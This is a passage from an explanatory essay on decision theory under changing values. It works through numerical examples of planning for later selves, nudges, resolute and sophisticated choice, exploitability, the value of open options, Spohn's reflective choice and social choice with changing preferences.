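The same problem arises if he grows to like Sophie's temperament before he can tell which it is. At that stage, being her parent has a utility of 6 for him given her actual temperament, and −2 given the other. Since he still thinks the two equally likely, being her parent has a utility of 2 for him. If we include her actual temperament in the outcome, the utility is 6, whichever temperament she has.

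His solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change the utilities of any past, present or possible later self. In this example that gives 6. But a prospective parent then has to list everything that any of her possible selves would care about, and she can't do that if Paul is right about transformative experiences.

Decision utilities may also change over time. If each self gives its own utilities the most weight, the largest weight keeps moving to a new self, and the person's decisions may change as a result.

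### Nudges that change values

Pettigrew has also applied his solution to nudges, which influence people's choices without removing options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. This test is hard to apply if a nudge changes the values people use to judge it. Suppose a careers website lists the police first, and Aneri applies because of that. She will approve of the nudge once she is an officer, but she would have approved just as much of a nudge towards conservation, so her later approval does not show which was better for her. Her present disapproval does not settle the question either, unless we think that nobody may nudge her towards values she does not yet hold.

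If we use decision utilities, neither self alone determines the choice. If we count only the selves in each life, a nudge towards the police is acceptable when her present self's share is below 0.086. But the people who run the website would need to know that share, and they can't work it out from her utilities. If they choose it for her, they are deciding how much her present values should count.

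## How should one plan for a later self who will choose by different values?

So far Aneri has made one choice and lived with it. But an officer can resign, and someone who turns down the police at 25 can apply again at 30. If her later self will also make decisions, the value of what she does today depends partly on what that self will do.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Fernando has to decide whether to bind himself to the charity scheme. In Pettigrew's version of the case, when Fernando retires he will want the money to go to his children, not to portraits. Suppose the two shared utilities are the good he does through charity and the good he does for his children. He weights them 0.7 and 0.3 now, and will weight them 0.3 and 0.7 when he retires. Giving all the money to either scores 1 for that recipient and 0 for the other. Suppose the scheme takes a tenth of the money in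 fees, so a gift through it scores 0.9 for charity.

| | Utility now | Utility at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Binds himself, and charity gets the money less the fee | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Stays free and gives to charity | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Stays free and gives to his children | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A naive chooser assumes that his preferences won't change. Naive Fernando sees no point in paying a fee to commit himself to something he expects to do anyway, so he leaves the choice open. When he retires, he gives the money to his children, which is the worst of the three outcomes by the weights he used when he planned.

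A sophisticated chooser predicts what his later self will do, treats it as a fact about the world, and works backwards from the last decision. Fernando would give to his children once retired, so staying free is worth 0.3 to him now. Binding himself is worth 0.63, so he pays the fee.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as an alternative in 1990. Resolute Fernando leaves himself free to choose, plans to give to charity, and does so at retirement because he planned to, although by then he would rather give to his children. Both selves prefer this result to the sophisticated one. His present self values it at 0.7 rather than 0.63, and his later self at 0.3 rather than 0.27. McClennen thought of resolute choice as cooperation between a person's present and future selves, and here cooperating saves them the fee.

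But the retired Fernando already has his part of the gain, and he can add another 0.4 to his utility by breaking the agreement. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls it a fundamental problem that people may not be psychologically able to manage resolute choice. Sophisticated choice avoids this problem because it is what game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no self can do better by departing from the plan when its turn comes. Resolute choice also violates separability, the principle that a decision should depend only on what can still happen from that point on.

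Fernando might value keeping his resolutions. If keeping this one adds more than 0.4 to his utility at retirement, he will give to charity without acting against his preferences. But a sophisticated chooser would predict this and also stay free. Resolute choice is a distinct rule only for someone who keeps to a plan even when abandoning it has higher utility for him at the time, counting any value he puts on keeping plans.

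A sophisticated chooser may also have reason to avoid information. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models an agent who can learn about the attributes of her options before she decides, and whose preferences may change between learning and deciding. If she foresees the change, she may choose not to learn about an attribute.

For example, suppose that Aneri, once she is an officer with weights of 0.8 on conformity and 0.2 on self-direction, will choose between two postings. The first scores 0.5 on both. The second scores 0.1 on self-direction and either 0.3 or 0.8 on conformity, with equal probability. If she doesn't know which, she will take the first, because it is worth 0.5 to her then and the second has an expected worth of 0.46. If she has learned that the second scores 0.8 on conformity, she will take it, because it is then worth 0.66. By her present weights it is worth only 0.485,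 less than the first posting's 0.5, so today she would rather her later self not find out.

We usually can't tell from one decision what kind of planner a person is. If Fernando stays free and later gives to his children, he may have been naive, or he may have wanted to give to them all along. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) gives conditions under which a set of choices from different budgets refutes the naive model or the sophisticated one, even though nobody can observe what a naive person was planning.

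### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

People whose weights change can spend money and get nothing in return. Suppose Aneri has joined the police but still has her old weights, and £100 is worth 0.01 to her both now and after training. The posting she is due to start next year has the same scores as the police job, so it is worth 0.485 to her now and will be worth 0.66 after training. She can pay to exchange it for a posting with the same scores as the conservation job, which is worth 0.645 to her now and will be worth 0.62 after training.

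She would now pay up to £1,600 for the exchange, and after training she would pay up to £400 to reverse it. If the personnel office charges £300 each time, she ends up with her original posting and £600 less. Each payment makes sense given her weights at the time. But if we count money as one of her shared utilities, she ends up worse off on that one and no better off on the others, so the two payments together violate the Pareto condition.

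Pettigrew has to take this seriously, because people who always give their current self the largest share can lose money in the same way. They could avoid these losses by fixing the shares for life, but he thinks the only principled fixed shares are equal ones, and he has other reasons not to require those.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected to Parfit's view that people may care less about later selves with whom they are less connected. Some of the mental states that connect a person to her later selves, like the memory of scratching her nose, fade in minutes, while others last for years. Connectedness therefore falls quickly at first and then slowly. An hour's delay makes a large difference to it if the delay starts now, but hardly any if it starts a year from now.

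Let D(d) be the fraction of its full value that a person now gives to a good d days away. Two conditions on D matter for the argument:

- **Stationarity**: D depends only on how far away the good is, and not on today's date.
- **Delay Consistency**: an extra day's wait reduces a good's value by the same proportion whenever that day comes.

Together they imply exponential discounting, D(d) = βᵈ for some fixed β. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that someone who satisfies Stationarity but violates Delay Consistency is exploitable, meaning that some series of offers would lead her to choose something worse than she could have had.

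Suppose D is 1 for today, 0.6 for tomorrow and 0.5 for the day after, and that a person's utility is proportional to how much chocolate she gets. She is due 5 blocks tomorrow. Today she will trade them for 6.5 blocks the day after, because 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.25 is more than 0.6 × 5 = 3. Tomorrow she will trade those 6.5 blocks for 4.5 that same day, because 4.5 is more than 0.6 × 6.5 = 3.9. The two trades leave her with 4.5 blocks tomorrow instead of the 5 she was due.

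Ahmed argues that rationality requires Stationarity, that discounting by connectedness violates Delay Consistency, and that the resulting exploitability is irrational. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires Stationarity. Someone whose first child is born today will remember today far better tomorrow than she would remember an ordinary day, so the date can reasonably affect how connected she is to tomorrow's self. Pettigrew accepts that a person whose days are all much alike could satisfy Stationarity and would then be exploitable, but he denies that being exploitable would make her irrational.

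He compares it with a familiar argument about belief. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. They will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and accept £4 for a promise to pay £10 if Andi is under six feet. Together, these bets lose them at least £5 whatever Andi's height. But this doesn't show that other degrees of confidence would serve them better in every situation. If Andi is under five feet and only the first bet is on offer, they gain £1, while someone only 70% confident would have turned it down.

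To show that his beliefs are defective, we would have to show that some alternative does better on average over all the bets he might face. Drawing on results by the statistician Mark Schervish, Pettigrew thinks we can do this for beliefs, because a single utility function measures all the winnings, but not for changing values, because no single utility function measures how well the decisions went. If Aneri had kept her old weights, she would not have paid to reverse the exchange, but the officer would think she had ended up with the wrong posting.

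I think Pettigrew is right that a change of values isn't irrational merely because someone could profit from it. But if Aneri knows about both offers in advance and still pays twice, she has planned badly. A sophisticated Aneri would see that she'd be spending the first £300 on a posting she will later pay to give up, so she would keep her original posting and the money. The possibility of being exploited gives her a reason to plan ahead, and she can do that without promising herself that her weights will stay the same.

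### What is an open option worth?

Fernando may pay to have fewer options later. People often try to keep more options open, for example by paying extra for a refundable ticket or asking an employer to hold a job. In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave a theory of this preference for flexibility, based on preferences among menus, which are sets of options from which a person will choose later. If Aneri knew her later preferences and agreed with them, a menu would be worth as much to her as its best item. If she doesn't know them, she may prefer a menu with both jobs to a menu with either job alone.

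Kreps assumed that a person ranks menus completely and transitively, and never ranks a menu below a smaller one it contains. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them still doesn't improve it after other options have been added. He proved that, for finitely many options, she ranks menus as if she had a list of possible later utility functions and scored each menu by adding up the highest utility it offers under each function.

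Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini developed the theory in 2001 by putting lotteries on the menus, which allowed them to use a version of the independence axiom. With finitely many possible later utility functions u₁, …, uₙ, the value of a menu M is

V(M) = π₁ × (the highest u₁ of any item in M) + … + πₙ × (the highest uₙ of any item in M).

Kreps's representation leaves a lot of freedom in the choice of later utility functions. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that a person's ranking of menus of lotteries essentially determines which later preferences are on her list. They also allowed for people who sometimes want a smaller menu by letting some of the numbers πᵢ be negative.

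Suppose that Aneri has probability p of coming to hold the later weights, whichever job she starts in, and that her two selves' utilities are on a common scale. If she commits herself to conservation, the expected value is 0.645(1 − p) + 0.62p. If she keeps both jobs open and her later self picks the better one, it is 0.645(1 − p) + 0.66p. Keeping both jobs open is therefore worth 0.04p more than committing. If p is 0.3, the difference is 0.012, or £120 at the rate we used for the postings.

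This calculation values each later choice by the utilities Aneri will have when she makes it. If she instead judges by her present weights, keeping the police job open is a risk rather than a benefit. With probability p her later self will take the job, leaving her with 0.485 instead of 0.645, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.16p in utility to close off the option.

Aneri's choices among menus also don't determine what the numbers πᵢ mean. If we double the later utility function uᵢ and halve πᵢ, every menu has the same value as before, so we can't read πᵢ as the probability that she will have uᵢ. If the open option is worth 0.012 to her, that could reflect a 30% chance of a later preference with strength 0.04 or a 10% chance of one with strength 0.12. She may also give a later self less weight because she cares less about it. The weight on a later utility function may thus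 combine how likely it is, how strongly that self wants things and how much she cares about that self.

We could estimate the probability separately from how often people like Aneri change their minds. If 30% do, dividing 0.012 by 0.3 gives 0.04. The 0.04 still combines the strength of the later preference with the later self's share. To separate those, we would need a common scale for the two selves.

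Someone may also want a larger menu even when she is sure of her preferences. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, studies people who value the act of choosing itself. Fernando might think it better to give to charity when he could have kept the money than to give because a contract compels him. He would then have a reason to avoid the contract even if he knew his later weights, so his wish to stay free would not be evidence that he is uncertain about them.

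### Reflective choice

In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposes that a person should plan according to whether she regards a possible change in herself as favourable or unfavourable. He argues that neither the ordinary method of optimising strategies nor sophisticated choice deals adequately with changes in belief and preference.

*Strategic Rationality*, an earlier preprint by Spohn, explains what is wrong with simply optimising. In its example, he can go to a dinner party in the country by taxi or in his own car. If he takes the car, he will be drunk by the end of the evening and will happily drive home. The table gives his utilities for the whole evening.

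| | As he will judge it when drunk | As he judges it sober |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Own car there, taxi home | −30 | −30 |
| Own car both ways | −5 | −50 |

He should use his sober judgement to value what he will do when drunk. Taking the car is then worth −50, so he should call a taxi. If he instead valued each later choice by the judgement he will have when he makes it, as in the calculation of Aneri's 0.04p, taking the car would be worth −5 and he would conclude that he should take it, which is plainly wrong.

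A sophisticated chooser also gets the right answer here, because she predicts her drunken choice and judges it by her present values. But present values are not always the better standard. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn describes two cases with the same decision tree. In one, a glossy brochure has made him want a €3,000 holiday. He can resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants it. In the other, he is about to walk down a street full of hawkers and doesn't want to buy anything. He can resolve to ignore them, or listen and risk changing his mind.

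In both cases he now assigns a utility of 1 to one option and 0 to the other, and his preference has a 50% chance of reversing if he leaves the matter open. Spohn thinks it reasonable to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the hawkers, although he doesn't claim that everyone must agree. Because the two cases have the same decision tree, no rule that uses only the tree and its probabilities and utilities can recommend both responses. Spohn gives a similar pair for changes of belief. A patient should take a harmless test that may tell him whether he needs treatment, while a traveller who may forget one of two possible departure times should write both down.

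Spohn's solution in the preprint has three steps. First, the person considers only plans that her later selves will actually carry out, as a sophisticated chooser does. Second, she assesses from the best standpoint within her reach what each later self will do. This is the standpoint she would have if she avoided every unfavourable change on the way and took every favourable one open to her. If there are several such standpoints, she averages them, weighted by their probabilities. Third, she chooses the plan with the highest expected utility on this assessment.

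We can apply these steps to the holiday and the hawkers:

| How he judges the later choice | Commit now | Leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| By his present values | 1 | 0.5 |
| By the values he will have when he makes it | 1 | 1 |
| By Spohn's rule, if the change would be favourable (the holiday) | 0.5 | 1 |
| By Spohn's rule, if the change would be unfavourable (the hawkers) | 1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, committing himself scores only 0.5 because, after a night's sleep, he would have a 50% chance of thinking the holiday was a mistake. In the last row, he uses the values he had before meeting the hawkers to judge what they might persuade him to buy.

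The rule also explains why the police option could be worth either 0.04p or −0.16p to Aneri. She should give something up to keep the option open if she thinks that coming to value conformity more would improve her judgement, and to close it off if she thinks it would corrupt her judgement. *Strategic Attribute Learning* makes a similar distinction about welfare. When preferences change because someone gives in to temptation, the original utility function seems the right one to use, but in general it is unclear which one is.

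Weighting utility functions by second-order utilities failed in Giang's case because the result depended on an arbitrary zero. Spohn's rule avoids this problem because it only requires a person to say which standpoints are better than others, and some may be incomparable. But the averaging in its second step needs a common scale. In the holiday case, doubling the utilities of the self who no longer wants to go would change the average without changing anyone's preferences.

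The more serious limitation is that Aneri may not regard the change as favourable or unfavourable. Drunkenness, forgetting and learning are easy to classify, but a shift of weight from self-direction to conformity looks more like a change of taste, which Spohn says may leave the two standpoints incomparable. His rough advice is not to care about such changes, which means neither seeking this one nor guarding against it. But she still has to decide whether to pay for the open option, and whose utilities to use to value it.

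### Policies that change the preferences they serve

A government faces this problem every year, since its policies affect what people later want. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, model it as a Markov decision process, a standard tool for decisions that follow one another. They have in mind groups for whom automated systems make a growing share of decisions. At each step the group is in a state s, which consists of its members' current utility functions. The planner picks an alternative, the group receives a reward R, and the group moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the alternative. A policy assigns an alternative to every state. Its value is

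V(policy, s) = R now + γ × (the expected value of the same policy from the next state),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Kulkarni and Neth place four axioms on the reward. Two are Arrow's weak Pareto and independence conditions, adapted to utilities. Under the third, the reward's ranking of alternatives must not change if we multiply every member's utilities by the same positive number and add a constant to each member's. Under the fourth, it must not matter which member has which utility function. It follows that in any one state, the reward ranks alternatives by the sum of the members' current utilities.

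Even so, the best policy can go against everyone's current preferences. Suppose alternative x has a total utility of 10 now and y has 8, and every member prefers x. If the planner picks x, nobody's preferences change and the total stays at 10 in every later period. If the planner picks y, people come to like it more, and its total is 12 in every later period. With γ = 0.9, always picking x is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, while always picking y is worth 8 + 0.9 × 12/(1 − 0.9) = 116, so the planner should pick y.

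The computer scientists David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia had argued that an organisation should never do this. Kulkarni and Neth reply that this rule may suit a series of separate votes but isn't compelling when the aim is long-run welfare. Their reply is persuasive if y is something like a public health measure that people resent at first and later value for good reason, but much less so if y makes people easier to please. The model doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures only how well the alternatives satisfy whatever preferences people have at the time.

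The axioms also don't determine how satisfaction before a change in people's preferences compares with satisfaction after it, a gap familiar from Broome's objection. The planner needs that comparison to decide whether to make the change. Kulkarni and Neth conclude that the reward must be one increasing function of total utility, the same in every state. But each axiom restricts only how the reward ranks alternatives within a state. We could subtract 3 from every reward in the state that y produces without violating any axiom, and the value of always picking y would fall from 116 to 89, below the 100 for x.
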